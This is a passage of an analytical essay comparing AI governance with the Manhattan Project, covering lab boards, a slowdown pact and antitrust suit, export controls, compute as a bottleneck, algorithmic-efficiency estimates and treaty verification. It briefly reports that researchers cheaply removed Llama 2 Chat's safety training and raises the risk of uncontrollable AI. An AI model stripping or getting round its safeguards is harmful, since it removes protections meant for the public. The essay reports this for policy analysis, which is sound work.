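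OpenAI's structure is supposed to protect it from some of this pressure. A non-profit foundation controls the company, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by campaigners, objects that the two boards have nearly the same members. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also directors of the company, and one of those, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline for adding such a member. The campaigners conclude that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. The overlap is a weakness, because directors who owe a duty to investors are judging whether the company serves investors too well. Still, the campaigners' conclusion is too strong, because the two pauses happened under this board and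 cost money.

In principle, rivals could remove the penalty for stopping by all stopping together. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together while safety measures caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating paying customers, which would breach the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion.

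Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver from the government, whereas Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that both remarks are now part of the case. A court may well decide that four executives did not make a binding agreement by praising a proposal in public. But the threat of a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep any real agreement vague, which would make it hard to check.

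According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They say that private agreements to show restraint let each firm avoid answering for its own conduct. This is partly right, since the public cannot hold four rivals to an agreement they made among themselves. But in July, senior staff at several labs had signed a statement saying that intense competitive pressure made it hard for a company to slow down alone, and asking the government to support a global effort instead. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a company can withstand this pressure for a while, but it is little evidence of whether one could pause for a year.

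Szilard's pact raised no such legal problem because physics departments were not selling anything to consumers, but company boards may need the state's permission to reach an agreement. Such a restriction would worsen the position of Chant's three gunmen, because they could not legally discuss lowering their guns.

### Where can a worried researcher turn?

In 1939, Szilard did not need an employer's permission to approach colleagues, editors or the President. In 1944, a physicist at Oak Ridge could go only through the chain of command, and secrecy rules stopped him from discussing the project even with most of the people who worked on it.

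An employee of a frontier lab has more ways to object than the Oak Ridge physicist had, but is less free than Szilard was. He can raise a concern with a manager, a safety team or the board, and since January 2026 a California law has protected certain staff who report serious risks to the authorities. He can also resign or join colleagues in a public protest. He usually can't show outsiders the evidence, because it belongs to the company.

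Outside assessors with access to the company's systems might help with this. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". In November the company named four organisations whose staff would work as "embedded assessors", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed with the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance.

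OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff. The assessors will see some internal models and training processes, which is much more than outsiders usually see. That may be enough to check particular claims about safety. The arrangement is less useful to an employee who wants to report something quietly, because the employer may learn of the conversation before it has really started.

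### How far are governments moving in?

The American government has described one of its AI programmes, the Genesis Mission, as a successor to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it by order in November 2025 and compared it with the wartime project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use AI there to speed up research. In December the department announced $320 million of investment and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

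The programme's funding is about a two-thousandth of what the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026. More importantly, the companies keep ownership of the models they contribute, while the government provides laboratories, data and problems. DuPont's position at Hanford was nearly the reverse, since it supplied skill and labour to a plant the government owned.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed that a company that owns its product can refuse some military uses of it. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, but it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to compel it under the Defense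 Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused to drop the two restrictions.

On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

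The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. That is a strong argument in a democracy, and anyone who wants the state to restrain AI companies has to take it seriously. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do. The company could set conditions only because it owned something the military wanted. Its refusal kept its own models out of those uses, but the military could still use other suppliers' models.

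In June the government went further and interfered with a product already on sale. Its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on laws about transferring sensitive technology abroad, which officials had never before applied to the mere use of an AI model.

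So the American government can take a model off the market at a few hours' notice, although the courts might not uphold this use of export law. Its power over training is much less clear, because a company can keep building a model that it is barred from selling to foreigners. Anthropic said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The physicists who wanted a statute on atomic energy got one in 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, and it covered the making of fissile material as well as its use.

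## Was uranium a bottleneck, and is compute one now?

A government that wants to control the making of fissile material can restrict access to the ore or to the plants that process it. During the war the United States and Britain bought up as much of the world's rich uranium ore as they could, but the plants proved much harder than the ore for anyone else to obtain. AI chips are in most respects closer to the plants, although people who want to govern AI through chips often compare them to uranium.

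### Buying up the ore

Before 1939 there was little demand for uranium. Companies mined its ore mainly for the radium in it, and sold some of the uranium as a colouring for glass and pottery. The richest deposit was at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, which is why Szilard and Wigner had wanted Einstein's help with Belgium. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, who ran the company that owned the mine, shipped about 1,200 tons of its ore to New York to keep it out of German hands. The ore sat in a warehouse on Staten Island until the Army bought it in September 1942.

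That ore was about 65 per cent uranium oxide, whereas American officials after the war were pleased to find ore with 0.3 per cent. The purchased ore contained roughly 600 tonnes of uranium. Ord estimates that each uranium-235 bomb needed about 10 tonnes, and that the plutonium programme, which made several bombs, needed about 500 tonnes. On these figures, a single purchase could have supplied the whole wartime effort.

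Most of the other powers also got uranium fairly easily. Germany had mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and seized stocks in Belgium, but Japan and the Soviet Union were short of it. When Germany fell, Soviet and American teams raced to find its uranium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, thought the uranium his side found brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium (another possible source of fissile material) wherever it could. Belgium agreed that September to give the United States and Britain first claim on the Congo's ore. By the end of the war the two countries controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord. Partly for this reason, Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build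 a bomb, but it took four.

The 90 per cent covered only high-grade ore. Low-grade ore is so abundant that Ord considers lasting control impossible, and the Soviet Union opened up deposits in Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. One uranium-235 bomb requires about 10,000 tonnes of rock containing 0.1 per cent uranium, ignoring losses. Mining that much is expensive but not difficult, particularly for a state that uses forced labour. The Trust probably delayed the Soviet programme somewhat, since the programme was still waiting for uranium in 1945, but it could not withhold uranium permanently.

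### The plant was the harder part

Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235. Extracting uranium-235 took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, because the only useful difference between it and the rest of the uranium is that its atoms are about 1 per cent lighter.

The Americans tried several separation methods at once. In electromagnetic separation, magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply. This method used existing technology and was the easiest to get working, but it cost the most for the separation it achieved and took 25 per cent of the project's budget. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more readily. One pass separates almost nothing, so the plant has to repeat the step thousands of times. Gaseous diffusion took another 27 per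 cent of the budget, and 89 per cent of that went on building the plant.

Plutonium offered a way to avoid enriching uranium. It is chemically different from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two. Ord estimates that the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But plutonium required reactors and a much more difficult bomb design.

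American, British and Soviet teams also worked on centrifuges, which spin the gas so that heavier molecules drift outwards, but gave up after practical problems. After the war, small Soviet and American teams got centrifuges to work through fairly minor improvements that relied on existing engineering techniques. These centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted the details. Separation was a bottleneck in 1944 partly because nobody had yet built a working centrifuge of this kind.

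### Chips as the modern equivalent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with the other things AI developers need, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and concludes that compute is the easiest to govern. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw tens of megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Inspectors can also count chips and calculate what they can do, but nobody can reliably measure talent in this way.

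Finally, very few firms make the chips. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading-edge ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make most of the fast memory. Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips supplied over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control.

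Chips are also scarce in the ordinary sense, since leaders of most major AI companies say they want more than they can get. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. Isotope separation took a similar share of Manhattan Project spending. The match is a coincidence, but in both cases most of the money went on equipment that few others could afford.

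In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare making chips to mining and refining uranium, and training a model to enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. They admit that the comparison is inexact, because a chip does the work and is not the material being worked on. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This correction helps their case, since the wartime attempt to control ore failed within a few years and the plants were the harder part to copy.

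### Who may buy the chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, partly loosened them later that year, and loosened them further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, where they had previously presumed a refusal. It caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and requires the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

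Compute, unlike enriched uranium, can be used remotely. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to restrict this. Exporters now need a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will be passed on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction.

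Smugglers get chips past the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Huawei also makes AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and they accounted for about 6 per cent of the chips in 2025.

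Huawei's chips are in some ways the modern version of low-grade uranium ore. Sastry and colleagues warn that buyers who can't get the best chips have a reason to use more of the worse ones, and that a country under restrictions has a reason to build its own supply chain. But substitute chips are much harder to produce in quantity than low-grade ore. Any mining company knows how to dig the ore, whereas nobody outside ASML knows how to make its best chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies restrict along with the chips.

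Rapid growth in the supply of chips also helps whoever controls that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about three-fifths of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the past year. A country that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind quickly, even if it keeps every chip it has.

### Where chips differ from uranium

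A government that knows someone is enriching uranium to weapons grade can make a good guess at the purpose. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and the November rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies for this reason. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is training there. Still, Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could control these without restricting laptops or phones, at least until somebody finds a practical way to train large models on linked gaming cards.

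Chips also give off no radiation. Customs officers can detect nuclear material at a port, and inspectors can work out its composition from what it emits, but a crate of AI chips looks like other electronics. A big data centre can be spotted by its power supply, but a small one is much harder to notice. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

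Training doesn't use chips up either. A reactor burns its fuel and needs more, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries. A chip that has trained one model can start on the next the same day. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A supplier who regrets a sale has to wait years for the chips to become obsolete, unless they contain some means of switching them off.

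The biggest difference is that a thief who steals a model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues point out that information about bomb designs has often not been enough to give a country a bomb, because the country still has to make the fissile material. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, and changing it can be very cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Someone who wants to run millions of copies still needs a great many chips, but one copy may be enough to do harm.

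### A requirement that shrinks

The amount of fissile material in a bomb depends largely on physics. Designers can reduce it somewhat by compressing the material or surrounding it with a reflector, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has used the same figures for decades when it works out how much missing material would matter. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, as developers find better algorithms and better data. A simple model of this is

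$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute the task needs today, $t$ is the time that passes, and $h$ is the time in which the requirement halves.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate $h$ at about 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the requirement halves every eight months, a task that needs 10²⁶ operations will need an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, after two years.

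Most later estimates show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability and found that the compute needed to reach a given point on it fell about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a 60-fold yearly fall by tracking the model that used the least training compute to reach each of several levels of ability.

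The table applies each rate to the same task. The last column shows how long it would take before a single H100 could complete the training in a year. One H100 performs about 10²² operations in a year if it runs at 30 per cent of its top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | $h$ | Needed after two years | One H100 is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 9 years |
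| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 2 years |

The last column is a rough guide, since one chip may not have enough memory for the job, and later chips will be better. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

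The price falls faster than the operation count because chips improve too. At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $500 million in early 2024. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If the operation count also halves every eight months, the price drops to about $30 million after two years. If the count falls tenfold each year instead, the price would be a little over $2 million, which a small company or a criminal gang could afford.

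The centrifuge had a similar effect on the nuclear bottleneck. A bomb still needed as much uranium-235 as before, but the plant that made it could be much smaller and easier to hide. That was a single fiftyfold gain. Software would match it in just under four years if the compute needed halves every eight months, or in about 20 months if it falls tenfold a year. There is no obvious reason for software gains to stop there.

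### How far to trust the formula

These estimates are shaky because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI's post, an earlier estimate by the same author assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, and correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

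The saving may also differ between large and small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer methods in small training experiments. At about 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations it tested reduced the computation needed about eightfold in total, but the savings grew with the size of the run. For 2023-sized models, it estimates that 72 per cent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on ever larger machines, and people with small clusters benefit less than the formula implies. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation.

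If most of the gains came from a couple of discoveries, AI resembles nuclear physics more than the usual picture of many small steps suggests, and keeping a few papers secret might have made a difference. But the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a committee like Breit's would have had little reason to block its publication.

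Better data, including distillation from larger models, is the other likely source of the gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation depends on someone else having already trained the larger model. A developer can therefore slow the fall a little by restricting access to its model's answers, an effect the formula leaves out.

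None of this means that everyone soon catches up with the frontier. The compute that goes into the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so the best models remain beyond the reach of small groups even as last year's become cheap. What limits on compute can do is delay people. If a group has $k$ times less compute than it needs for some ability, and its supply stays the same, it has to wait

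$$\text{delay} = h \log_2 k.$$

A hundredfold shortage lasts about four and a half years when $h$ is 8 months, and two years when $h$ is 3.6 months. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that control over compute may determine when and to whom a dangerous ability spreads, but not whether it spreads, and that society should use the time to prepare defences. Some abilities need so little compute that controlling it would hardly delay them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and a similar model might help someone design a pathogen.

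Researchers themselves influence $h$. Anyone who publishes a way to train models with less compute shortens the delay that export controls are meant to cause. Frontier labs already keep many such methods secret for commercial reasons, which also makes the controls more effective. A university researcher who favours limits on compute has some reason to keep a large efficiency gain unpublished, as Szilard did with the graphite measurement, although most gains are probably too small to be worth withholding.

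### Could anyone check?

Rival states would be unlikely to accept a joint limit on AI training unless each could check that the others were complying. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear testing. For each type of agreement, the strongest system of checks in wide use has had no known major failure. Baker concludes that, with the right preparations, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

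His approach relies on features in the chips themselves, such as an activity log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that the features were intact. Companies and states would worry about their secrets, as they did with nuclear inspections. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear plants.

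The first preparation is to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. The second is to start an incomplete system early, with powers that states can extend when they are willing. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA's inspections began with research reactors.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful. It argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect harm from an AI system before it happens. This objection is weak against counting chips, which is a physical measurement, but stronger against rules about what a model can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model's hacking skill reaches a certain level. A log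 on the chip could show how much compute went into training, but someone would still have to test the model's hacking skill, and developers could dispute the test.

Baker's evidence is also thinner than "no known major failure" suggests, as he partly acknowledges. The strongest checks against the spread of weapons date only from the late 1990s, and few states have tried to cheat them. The weaker system before them was designed around sites that governments declared, and it missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to a bomb while working in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. States strengthened the system after the 1991 Gulf War exposed this.

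Undeclared sites would become a bigger problem for AI as the compute requirement fell. Baker's proposal covers training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and he says any threshold should come down as algorithms improve. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 10,000 H100s a year. After two years of algorithmic improvement at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, reaching the same ability would take about 100 H100s, or 13 standard servers in a single room.

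## How much depended on the war, and on the bomb being a weapon?

Physicists who had rejected secrecy in 1939 accepted it in 1940, and US government funding grew from an initial $6,000 to nearly $2 billion. Fear of Germany explains much of both changes. Machine learning researchers have no common enemy of that kind, and they disagree about how dangerous their work is.

### One fear, two conclusions

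In February 1939 Szilard asked Joliot to publish less because of the danger of a German bomb. By August the same danger led him to ask Roosevelt to support research. The two requests were somewhat at odds, since secrecy was worth the trouble only if German physicists might otherwise miss something, while the case for building a bomb assumed they would find it anyway. Someone who didn't know which was true could reasonably want both.

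In Britain, Frisch and Peierls, both exiles from Germany, made the case for building the bomb. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot's, had published an estimate of 44 tons for uranium's critical mass, or 13 tons with a reflector around it. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated the critical mass for nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons as "a pound or two". This was much too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, though it would have worked with less. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon and that the best answer was the threat of a similar one. They therefore recommended that Britain start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German scientists were probably working on it too.

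The new estimate mattered as much as the fear, because nobody could have dropped a bomb containing 44 tons of uranium on London. The estimate led to a British report in July 1941, which put the cost of a plant making ten bombs a year at $20 million. The American plants eventually cost more than 40 times that. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee, did not show the report to his scientists, and it stayed filed away until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have finished a bomb during the war without the British programme. If he is right, the American commitment owed a good deal to a cost estimate that was far too low.

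### What the fall of France changed

A few American physicists began holding back papers in early 1940, when the western front was still quiet. Germany attacked France on 10 May and entered Paris on 14 June, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Breit set up his committee during those weeks and met little resistance. Lawrence is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind, since he said he would have opposed the committee six months earlier. France's defeat helped turn a practice that a few physicists had adopted at Szilard's request into a rule for the whole field.

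The war also exposed a weakness in the 1939 plan to keep results from Germany, under which the Americans would have exchanged withheld papers with laboratories in England, France and Denmark. By the end of June 1940 German troops occupied Paris and Copenhagen, where copies would have been held.

The same shock also brought in the government. Five days after the French armistice, Roosevelt created a national committee for defence research under Vannevar Bush, and it took over the uranium work. Physicists got the discipline they had failed to impose on themselves, but within two years they no longer controlled it. A war or a disaster might unite machine learning researchers just as quickly, but it would probably bring in the government too.

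### Was anyone else racing?

In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb programme. Its physicists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a weapon would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other armaments needed the materials and workers. Small-scale reactor research continued. Groves took charge of the American project three months later, so the United States spent more than 99 per cent of the project's money after Germany had made that decision.

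Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans around 1960 and later campaigned against the weapons, considered the race an illusion for this reason. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. On this view, the scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by as much as ten years. Without their work, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control it could have been easier to reach. Nobody can test that, but the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer too, since it learned so much from American and British secrets.

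Ord judges the decision to race by what people knew at the time, and finds it reasonable. Germany had discovered fission and started an official project early. It also had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Heisenberg later recognised that the physicists could have asked for a much larger programme then, but they didn't. Germany probably had too few outstanding scientists. Half of the nuclear physicists in Germany whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated.

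These two judgements are compatible, because a decision can be reasonable and still rest on a mistake. A simple model shows where they come apart. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival is really building the weapon, $b$ what racing gains if it is, and $c$ what racing costs if it isn't. Racing is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If $b$ is nine times $c$, a 10 per cent chance is enough. For people who imagined Hitler as the only ruler with a bomb, $b$ was enormous, so even a small chance justified starting. But by the same rule, they should stop once $q$ falls far enough. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, yet the work went on. Joseph Rotblat left the project over this, and almost nobody followed him. The mistaken-race argument is therefore much stronger against continuing the project than against starting it.

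The formula also treats $q$ as fixed, though racing can raise it. Ord believes that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

The Allies feared a German bomb but did surprisingly little to find out whether one existed. They repeatedly sabotaged the heavy-water plant in Norway, but they hardly spied on the German programme until after the Normandy landings. Because they knew so little, fear led them into other projects too. In late 1942 American scientists began to worry that Germany might already have a reactor and could use its radioactive waste to poison food supplies. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would do the most harm inside the body, so that the United States could poison food in the same way. They dropped the idea when further analysis made such a German attack look unlikely.

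Better information could sometimes have sped up work on the bomb rather than slowed it. Ord thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 what the Americans were planning, it would very likely have expanded its programme instead of shelving it.

The Americans made a similar mistake after the war. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. A secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, against about 40 American missiles. Officials have also underestimated their rivals, as Groves did when he thought the Soviet bomb might be twenty years away. These errors are a reason to distrust confident claims about a rival's strength or weakness.

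### Is there an AI race with China?

Chinese companies are openly building strong AI models. They publish the weights of many of them, and outside testers put the best open models only months behind the American frontier. In this sense the rivalry is real, whereas the rivalry with Germany over the bomb was not after 1942. It is less clear that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to reach some decisive level of AI first, which is the threat an American crash programme would be meant to answer.

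A specialist in military AI whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed rejects the term "arms race" and calls the rivalry an "adoption competition", noting that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. That figure excludes private investment, and American companies are already investing a share of the economy several times larger than the Manhattan Project's at its peak, without any equivalent of Einstein's letter. If that spending rests partly on a mistaken belief about China, no single official decided on it or can reverse it.

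The lesson of the mistaken race is to check that the threat is real before racing, and to be wary when people with secret information say there is no time. Ord's defence of racing supports an AI race less than it may seem to, because it relies on an unusually bad outcome, Hitler as the sole owner of the bomb. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that losing to China would be comparably bad, and has to keep checking whether the threat is still there.

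Even then, the argument works only if winning makes the winner safer. An American bomb was mainly a danger to other countries. The exception was a possibility Teller noticed in the summer of 1942, that the heat of an atomic explosion might in theory set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. The physicists took this seriously. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than running such a risk. Further calculations persuaded the group that the reaction could not happen.

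Secrecy kept outsiders from checking those calculations, and Ord is uneasy about relying on them. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the blast, which was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

Some of the dangers people see in AI resemble Teller's fire more than Hitler's bomb. Getting there first may help if the worry is that a hostile government will misuse a powerful system. But if the worry is that nobody will be able to control the system, winning in a hurry could be as bad as losing, and $b$ becomes very small. In one model that Hatz reviews, safety research can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

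### A bomb does one thing

All of this assumes that AI can usefully be compared with a bomb. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, disagrees in his 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that a nuclear weapon has one function, while AI is closer to industrialisation, a change that reaches every part of the economy. Some factories could make weapons, but free societies didn't therefore let governments requisition any factory they liked. They banned or regulated particular uses, and he would treat AI the same way.

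During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some people argued that no state would tolerate a private company that built nuclear weapons and dictated how the army could use them. Patel replied that several companies can build frontier models, so the government can buy from another one. He also feared that a law aimed at "catastrophic risk" would be vague enough for an administration to use against a model that criticised its tariffs.

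Horowitz and Kahn develop the objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is still the bomb. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude weapon changes its position in the world. AI, like engines or aircraft carriers, gradually becomes more valuable as its performance improves. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven. They would rely on regulators like those for medicines and aviation rather than a nuclear-style inspectorate.

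The private sector's role strengthens their case. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They also see no equivalent in machine learning of the line between civilian and military nuclear work. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, but a model that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

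AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) contrast the proven destruction of 1945 with the existential risk from AI, for which they found no hard scientific evidence. They complain that speculation about catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries.

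### How much of the comparison survives?

Most of these objections are about treaties and inspectors, so they matter less to a comparison of how researchers behaved. The objection that machine learning has had no Hiroshima matters least, because Szilard, Fermi and Joliot argued about secrecy more than six years before anyone had exploded a bomb. Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical, and their evidence was disputed too.

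The physicists did have an advantage, though, because much of their dispute was about quantities that could be measured or calculated. Once they knew the number of neutrons per fission and had a good estimate of the critical mass, the doubters had to concede. Machine learning has no single number that would settle whether a future system will be catastrophic. Evidence about particular abilities is much better than it was in 2023, because AI models have found serious software flaws and broken into a real company's systems, but nobody can work out from this how likely extinction is.

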